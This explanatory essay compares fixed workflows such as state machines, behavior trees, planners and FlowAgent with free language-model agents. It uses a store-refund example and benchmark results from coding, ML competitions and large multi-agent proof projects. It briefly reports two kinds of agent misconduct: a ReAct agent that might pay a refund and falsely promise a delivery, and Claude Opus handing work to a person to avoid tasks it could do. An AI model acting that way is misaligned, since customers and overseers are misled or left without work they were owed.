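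In the behavior tree, the first two branches fail because $120 is above the limit and no approval is on file, so the tick reaches the last branch, AskManager. The designer wrote this branch for large refunds, but it also handles everything else the other branches reject. If the manager approves, the tree pays $120 and returns "success". If the manager answers "yes, once the old machine is back", the store's system has no approval to record, and AskManager keeps returning "running".

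Given the goal Refunded, the planner finds the valid plan LookUpOrder, AskManager, IssueRefund. This plan can issue the refund before the old machine has come back, because no variable in the world state records the return and so no precondition can require it. Given the goal Exchanged, the planner finds no plan, because no action has that effect. This failure is safer, since the harness can detect it and call a person.

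A ReAct agent chooses its own next step and would probably understand the request, but it has the same four actions, so it can't send a coffee machine either. It might explain this to the customer, or it might pay the $120 and promise a delivery that won't happen.

Customers can also upset a workflow that does cover their request. Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *FlowAgent*, describe three ways in which this happens in conversations:

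- The customer changes or cancels the request halfway through.
- The customer skips a step or goes back to an earlier one.
- The customer doesn't answer the agent's question.

They also express the problem as a formula. When code controls the workflow, the model at step v chooses its action a_t as follows:

a_t ← M_v(φ_v(H_{t−1}), ψ_v(G))

H_{t−1} is the conversation history, and φ_v selects the part that the model receives at step v. G is the whole workflow, and ψ_v(G) is the part that continues from v. A model can correctly identify what the customer wants and still be unable to act on it because the right step lies outside ψ_v(G). In Shi and colleagues' example, a patient who is booking a hospital appointment wants to pause, ask about an illness and then continue. To allow this, the designer has to add transitions at many points. Harel's superstates and history entrances would simplify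 the diagram, but the designer would still have to anticipate the interruption.

### Why games are favorable ground

The difficulty of handling unforeseen tasks was less visible in games because the same studio built the characters and their world. Level designers mark where a character can take cover and which objects it can use, so the world is already labeled with the information the character's rules need. If characters can't deal with a certain kind of door, the studio can improve the characters or remove the door. The designer of an agent for an online store doesn't have that second option, because customers decide what to ask for.

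The player's options are limited too. A player can move, shoot, throw a grenade or hold a door shut, but can't offer a soldier half of the ammunition in exchange for safe passage unless the studio has built that option. New situations in a game are therefore mostly new combinations of known events, which behavior trees and planners handle well. The program can also look up what is happening in the game, whereas a store often has to rely on what the customer says.

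Mistakes in games are usually harmless, as when Monolith's soldiers unexpectedly watched a grenade land, but a designer can't assume the same of mistakes made by an agent that handles payments.

A store can get some of these advantages by limiting the requests customers can make. If customers have to choose "refund" or "exchange" on a form, the agent no longer has to interpret an open-ended message. But the form has no option for a customer who wants both.

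### An agent that gains states during a run

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a state machine has no state for a new phenomenon. It adapts an experiment from child psychology in which a device lights up when the right objects are on it. The agent has five objects and up to 75 actions to find out which objects matter, and whether the device needs all of those objects or any one of them.

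In the main test, the rule changes without warning after a set number of successes. At first the device needs objects A and B together. Later it needs C, D and E, which is one of ten possible groups of three. Alderete and colleagues compared three agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- One agent had no state machine.
- Another had four fixed states, for testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying the answer.
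- The last agent started with the same four states and could gain more. From the tenth step, a smaller model rated from 0 to 10 how strongly recent events suggested that a working rule had stopped working. At 6 or above, the program added a state for investigating a rule change and told the agent about it.

Each agent had 50 runs:

| Outcome | No states | Four fixed states | Expandable states |
|---|---|---|---|
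| Answered before the rule changed, correct | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Answered right after the change, wrong | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Continued under the new rule, correct | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Continued under the new rule, wrong | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| All correct answers | 35 | 34 | 45 |

The agent that could add states clearly did best, although the others could also represent the change. The main problem for the agent with fixed states was that it often gave the old answer too soon. When it did continue under the new rule, it found the answer in 31 of 33 runs (94%), compared with 41 of 43 (95%) for the agent that could add states.

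A planner can't use a variable that its world state lacks, but a language model inside a state can still use anything in its context, even if the instructions for that state don't mention it. The new state seems to have helped mostly by making the agent continue, and the message alone might have done this. The program always added the state and sent the message together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

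Before the runs, people had also written the extra states and the conditions for adding them, including those for a changed rule. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed state machine could have contained all of them from the start. The experiment therefore tests only problems that the designer foresaw and had already prepared solutions for. ReAcTree and LLM-HBT go further by adding branches that nobody wrote beforehand, but they still build those branches from actions that people have defined.

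In other tests, extra states helped little or not at all:

- When any one object was enough after the change, the agent with expandable states answered correctly in 98 of 110 runs. The agent without states managed 96, and the one with fixed states 85.
- When the right objects worked only 70% of the time, the three agents scored between 73% and 77%. The program noticed the unreliable results in 77% of the runs, but the state it added didn't help the agent deal with them.
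- When the order of the objects mattered, the agent with expandable states succeeded in 30% of its runs and the agent without states in 20%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Recognizing a new kind of situation is not enough, because the new state must also contain a good method for handling it. The monitoring also made runs 30% to 50% more expensive. Alderete and colleagues revised both the agents and the tests over more than ten rounds with one family of models, so other models and tasks may give different results.

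### Fixed workflows and free agents in programming

Programming is a better domain for studying the order of steps separately, because a coding agent with a command line can do most of what a programmer can and so rarely lacks an action it needs.

Agentless (2024), the best-known fixed workflow, has a model find the faulty code, write a repair and validate it, always in that order. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as evidence that a fixed workflow fixes bugs better than an agent that plans its own steps. That conclusion was reasonable with the models of 2024.

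*From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects with hidden tests. The table shows the share of problems solved:

| Model | Model chooses the steps | More structured workflow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent, 23.2% | Agentless, 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent, 33.6%; with added tools, 49.0%; OpenHands, 53.0% | Agentless, 50.8%; PatchPilot, 53.6% |
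| Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent, 76.8%; OpenHands, 77.6% | None listed |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent, 82.6% | None listed |

With GPT-4o, the fixed workflow's solve rate was 15.6 percentage points higher than the free agent's. Free agents with good tools had caught up by the time they were run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later results come from free agents, including mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code and leaves nearly all decisions to the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent came within one point of OpenHands, which has a far richer set of tools.

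The table shows that a model can solve most of the problems without Agentless. It doesn't prove that Agentless would now do worse, because the figures come from different groups that used different settings, and no source in this collection tested Agentless with the newest models.

*Kimi-Dev* (2025) argues that fixed workflows fall behind on repairs that need several rounds of changes, because the developer has set the number of rounds in advance. It also found that training a model on the separate stages of a workflow made its later training as an agent without a fixed workflow more stable and efficient. This training puts the designer's knowledge into the model instead of the harness.

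### Changing the harness but not the model

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) made a fairer comparison in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* by giving agents the same models, hardware and time. The agents had up to 24 hours to build machine learning systems for past public competitions, in which the best human entries had won medals. The researchers added one piece of structure at a time, mostly with the open model GLM 5.2.

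The largest improvement came from letting the model run code and work with files instead of only writing a script in a chat. Adding more structure after that helped little. Among four rules for choosing which earlier solution the agent should improve next, the widest gap between any two was 2.7 percentile points, which could be chance. An agent called Malena, which worked in one long session and made these choices itself, won medals more often than agents using any of the four rules.

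Adding agents did not help either. Malena won medals in 55.7% of runs on a set of 14 tasks. The rate was 45.2% when the harness encouraged it to delegate work to other agents, 52.4% when three copies worked separately, and 33.3% when the copies could also send each other messages.

With GLM 5.2, Malena also beat four published systems that had much more elaborate harnesses, winning medals in 62.5% of the competitions compared with 47.1% for the best of the four. This may be because the agent did roughly what the other harnesses were built to make models do. The records of its runs show that it tried different techniques early on, then concentrated on improving its results and reused its earlier code.

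Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that weaker models still benefit from a workflow written by people, but their evidence is thin. With the smaller model Gemma 4, a system called MLEvolve did better than Malena on average, though the uncertainty ranges for the two systems' medal rates overlapped.

Structure did save money. Malena runs as a single long session that keeps resending its growing history, so its calls to GLM 5.2 cost about $12 per run, compared with $2 for AiScientist, one of the other systems. AiScientist also performed about as well as Malena on a newer test of 40 scientific tasks. With the model Kimi K3, it beat the best published result on 27.1% of the tasks, and Malena did so on 26.7%.

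Another experiment tested whether a harness improves as its developers add to it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) ran 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code with the same model on 50 problems from SWE-bench. Brilliantov and colleagues report no significant improvement across the releases, but with 50 problems and two runs of each, the test could easily miss a small one.

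#### Where the harness still matters

Results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, seem to contradict this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* compared public entries that used the same model in different harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 76.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 59.4% and 80.2%. Of the 20 models with entries in at least three harnesses, 14 had scores that varied by 10 points or more.

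These entries also differed in their prompts and budgets, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. More importantly, besides fixing the order of steps, a harness determines how much of a command's output the model sees, what stays in the context and what happens when a command hangs. A strong model can benefit from these other functions and still do better when it chooses its own steps.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) proposes that extra structure mostly makes up for a model's weaknesses on short problems, while a good harness lets a strong model do more on complex ones. The results from programming fit this, but those from robots are less consistent. On new tasks, BT-Agent's lead over ReAct neither shrank nor grew steadily with model size.

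The programming results therefore suggest only that a fixed order of steps now adds little to a strong model's success when a task has clear feedback and failed attempts have minor consequences. None of these experiments tested whether a model without guards would avoid a harmful action.

### How the teams behind the 2026 proofs worked

The large mathematical proofs of 2026 are an even harder test for unconstrained agents, because nobody could have written down the steps in advance.

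OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a loose organization of agents studying whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. The agents worked in groups and could message others in their group. OpenAI's staff gave some groups versions of the problem to prove and others versions to disprove, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches.

Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Later the staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the answer 88 hours after the start, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it. People chose the questions and moved ideas between groups, but the account contains no fixed series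 of steps for the agents.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean needed more structure. Anthropic says its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together well. Work from these attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, not counting routine code. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the research group that built Prove2Me, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

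In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents decided what to prove next using a structure of statements, each linked to the statements its proof depends on. The structure resembles the preconditions in a planner, except that the agents wrote the entries themselves. The paper reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. Before agents worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. On the seventh day of the run, a rearrangement of the structure meant that some theorems no longer counted as leading to the goal.

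In November, a team repeated the proof with 1,000 agents. These agents used general tools and a shared database, with several layers of safety controls, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). A stronger model may have made the specialized platform less necessary, but the number of agents also changed. The agents still needed a shared record of the work.

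Other experience with teams is mixed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have more trouble as long-lived equals without a hierarchy. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, however, 16 agents worked on the same code without active human intervention and produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system.

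In the Fermat project, people fixed the goal, the form of the shared record and the test for accepting a proof, but they did not prescribe the steps for reaching the goal. This works unusually well in mathematics because Lean rejects wrong proofs and a mistake wastes only computing time. The online store, by contrast, has no program that can tell whether a customer's complaint is true.

### Whether the agent should act or stop

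Critics of designer-authored structure argue that it limits how much an agent gains from a better model. Brilliantov and colleagues connect their results with the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) adds that developers have to keep updating a workflow by hand but can redirect an autonomous agent in ordinary language.

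A simple calculation shows how the limit works. Suppose a workflow covers a share c of all requests, and the model handles a covered request correctly with probability p. The agent then succeeds on

c × p

of all requests. If c is 90% and p is 80%, the agent succeeds 72% of the time. A much better model with p = 99% raises this to 89%, but no model can raise it above 90%. A free agent might start at 60% and later reach 95%.

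Defenders can reply that this calculation counts every uncovered request as a failure. If the agent stops and hands such a request to a person, the customer may still get what they want. Stopping is worthwhile when

e × D > H

where e is the probability that the agent would get the request wrong, D is the damage from a mistake and H is the cost of involving a person. If a mistake costs the store $120 and a handover costs $5, the agent should stop whenever its chance of error is above about 4%. If tests will catch a faulty repair to a program before anybody uses it, D is close to zero and the agent should try. It is therefore consistent to want a free agent for fixing bugs and a strict one for paying refunds.

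The defenders' argument assumes that the agent notices when a request is outside its rules, but it may not. A fixed structure stops only where its designer specified. When the customer asked for both a refund and an exchange, the state machine and the behavior tree could still evaluate all their conditions, so both continued.

The developer can add a check at the start, where a model decides whether the customer wants anything besides a refund, but this check will sometimes be wrong. If one request in ten is outside the rules and the check catches 90% of those, one request in a hundred will still follow a path that doesn't fit it.

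### Leaving room for unforeseen requests

#### A state in which the model works freely

The developer can add a state to the state machine for tasks the other states don't cover. In that state, the model chooses its own steps, as in a ReAct loop. If a customer asks for an exchange, for example, the model could look up the order, ask which replacement the customer wants and write a proposal for the manager.

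The tools in this state determine how risky it is. If they include IssueRefund without a guard, the agent can make the same mistake as the original ReAct agent, and the rest of the state machine won't prevent it. If they only let the agent read records, ask questions and write drafts, a misunderstanding does little harm. The developer also has to decide how the agent leaves the state, since an agent that has just promised an exchange shouldn't return to a workflow that can only pay refunds.

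#### A handover to a person

If the agent passes on enough information, a person can handle requests that no rule covers. For the exchange, the staff member needs the customer's original message and a list of what the agent has already done. Otherwise, the store might pay the $120 twice.

Handing tasks to a person is slow and expensive if it happens often. An agent can also do it to avoid work it could do itself, as Claude Opus often did in the tests of Soteria when it had no plan. The store should therefore keep a record of its handovers. The designer can then add exchanges to the workflow if many customers ask for them, or leave them to a person if only one customer a year does.

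#### Limits on actions but not on their order

FlowAgent gives each action a list of earlier actions it depends on, and otherwise lets the model choose. In the hospital example, the agent has to check the hospital before the department, and the department before it looks for appointments. Answering a question unrelated to the booking doesn't depend on any earlier action, so the agent can do it at any time.

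Code applies these limits twice. Before the model chooses, a program gives it a list of the actions that are currently unavailable. If the model chooses one of them anyway, the program rejects the choice and returns the reason. A patient can therefore switch hospitals halfway through, and the agent checks the new one. But if the patient says "Just tell me the result of the appointment", the agent can't announce a result before it has made the booking.

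Shi and colleagues tested FlowAgent on 56 workflows from three collections, with a language model simulating the users. They report that it followed the workflows and handled requests outside them. Simulated users may be more cooperative than real ones, and the requests outside the workflows belonged to three types the researchers had defined beforehand.

The store could use the same approach for exchanges. It would add an action called SendReplacement and require that the old machine is back before the agent uses SendReplacement or IssueRefund in an exchange. It would also need a rule about the total:

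R + E ≤ P

R is the amount the store has refunded on an order, E is the price of any replacements it has sent, and P is what the customer originally paid. The exchange passes because $120 + $60 = $180. If the agent had already refunded the full $180, the rule would block the replacement. Refunds above $100 would still need the manager's approval.

With these rules, the designer doesn't need a path for each kind of request. The same limits apply if the customer exchanges two items, changes their mind or asks for the money first and the replacement later. A better model can handle more requests without changes to the rules.

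The designer still has to foresee how the store could lose money, though there are probably far fewer ways for that to happen than things a customer might ask for. For example, the rule treats all payments alike, so if a customer paid part of the price with a gift voucher, it could let the agent turn the voucher into cash.
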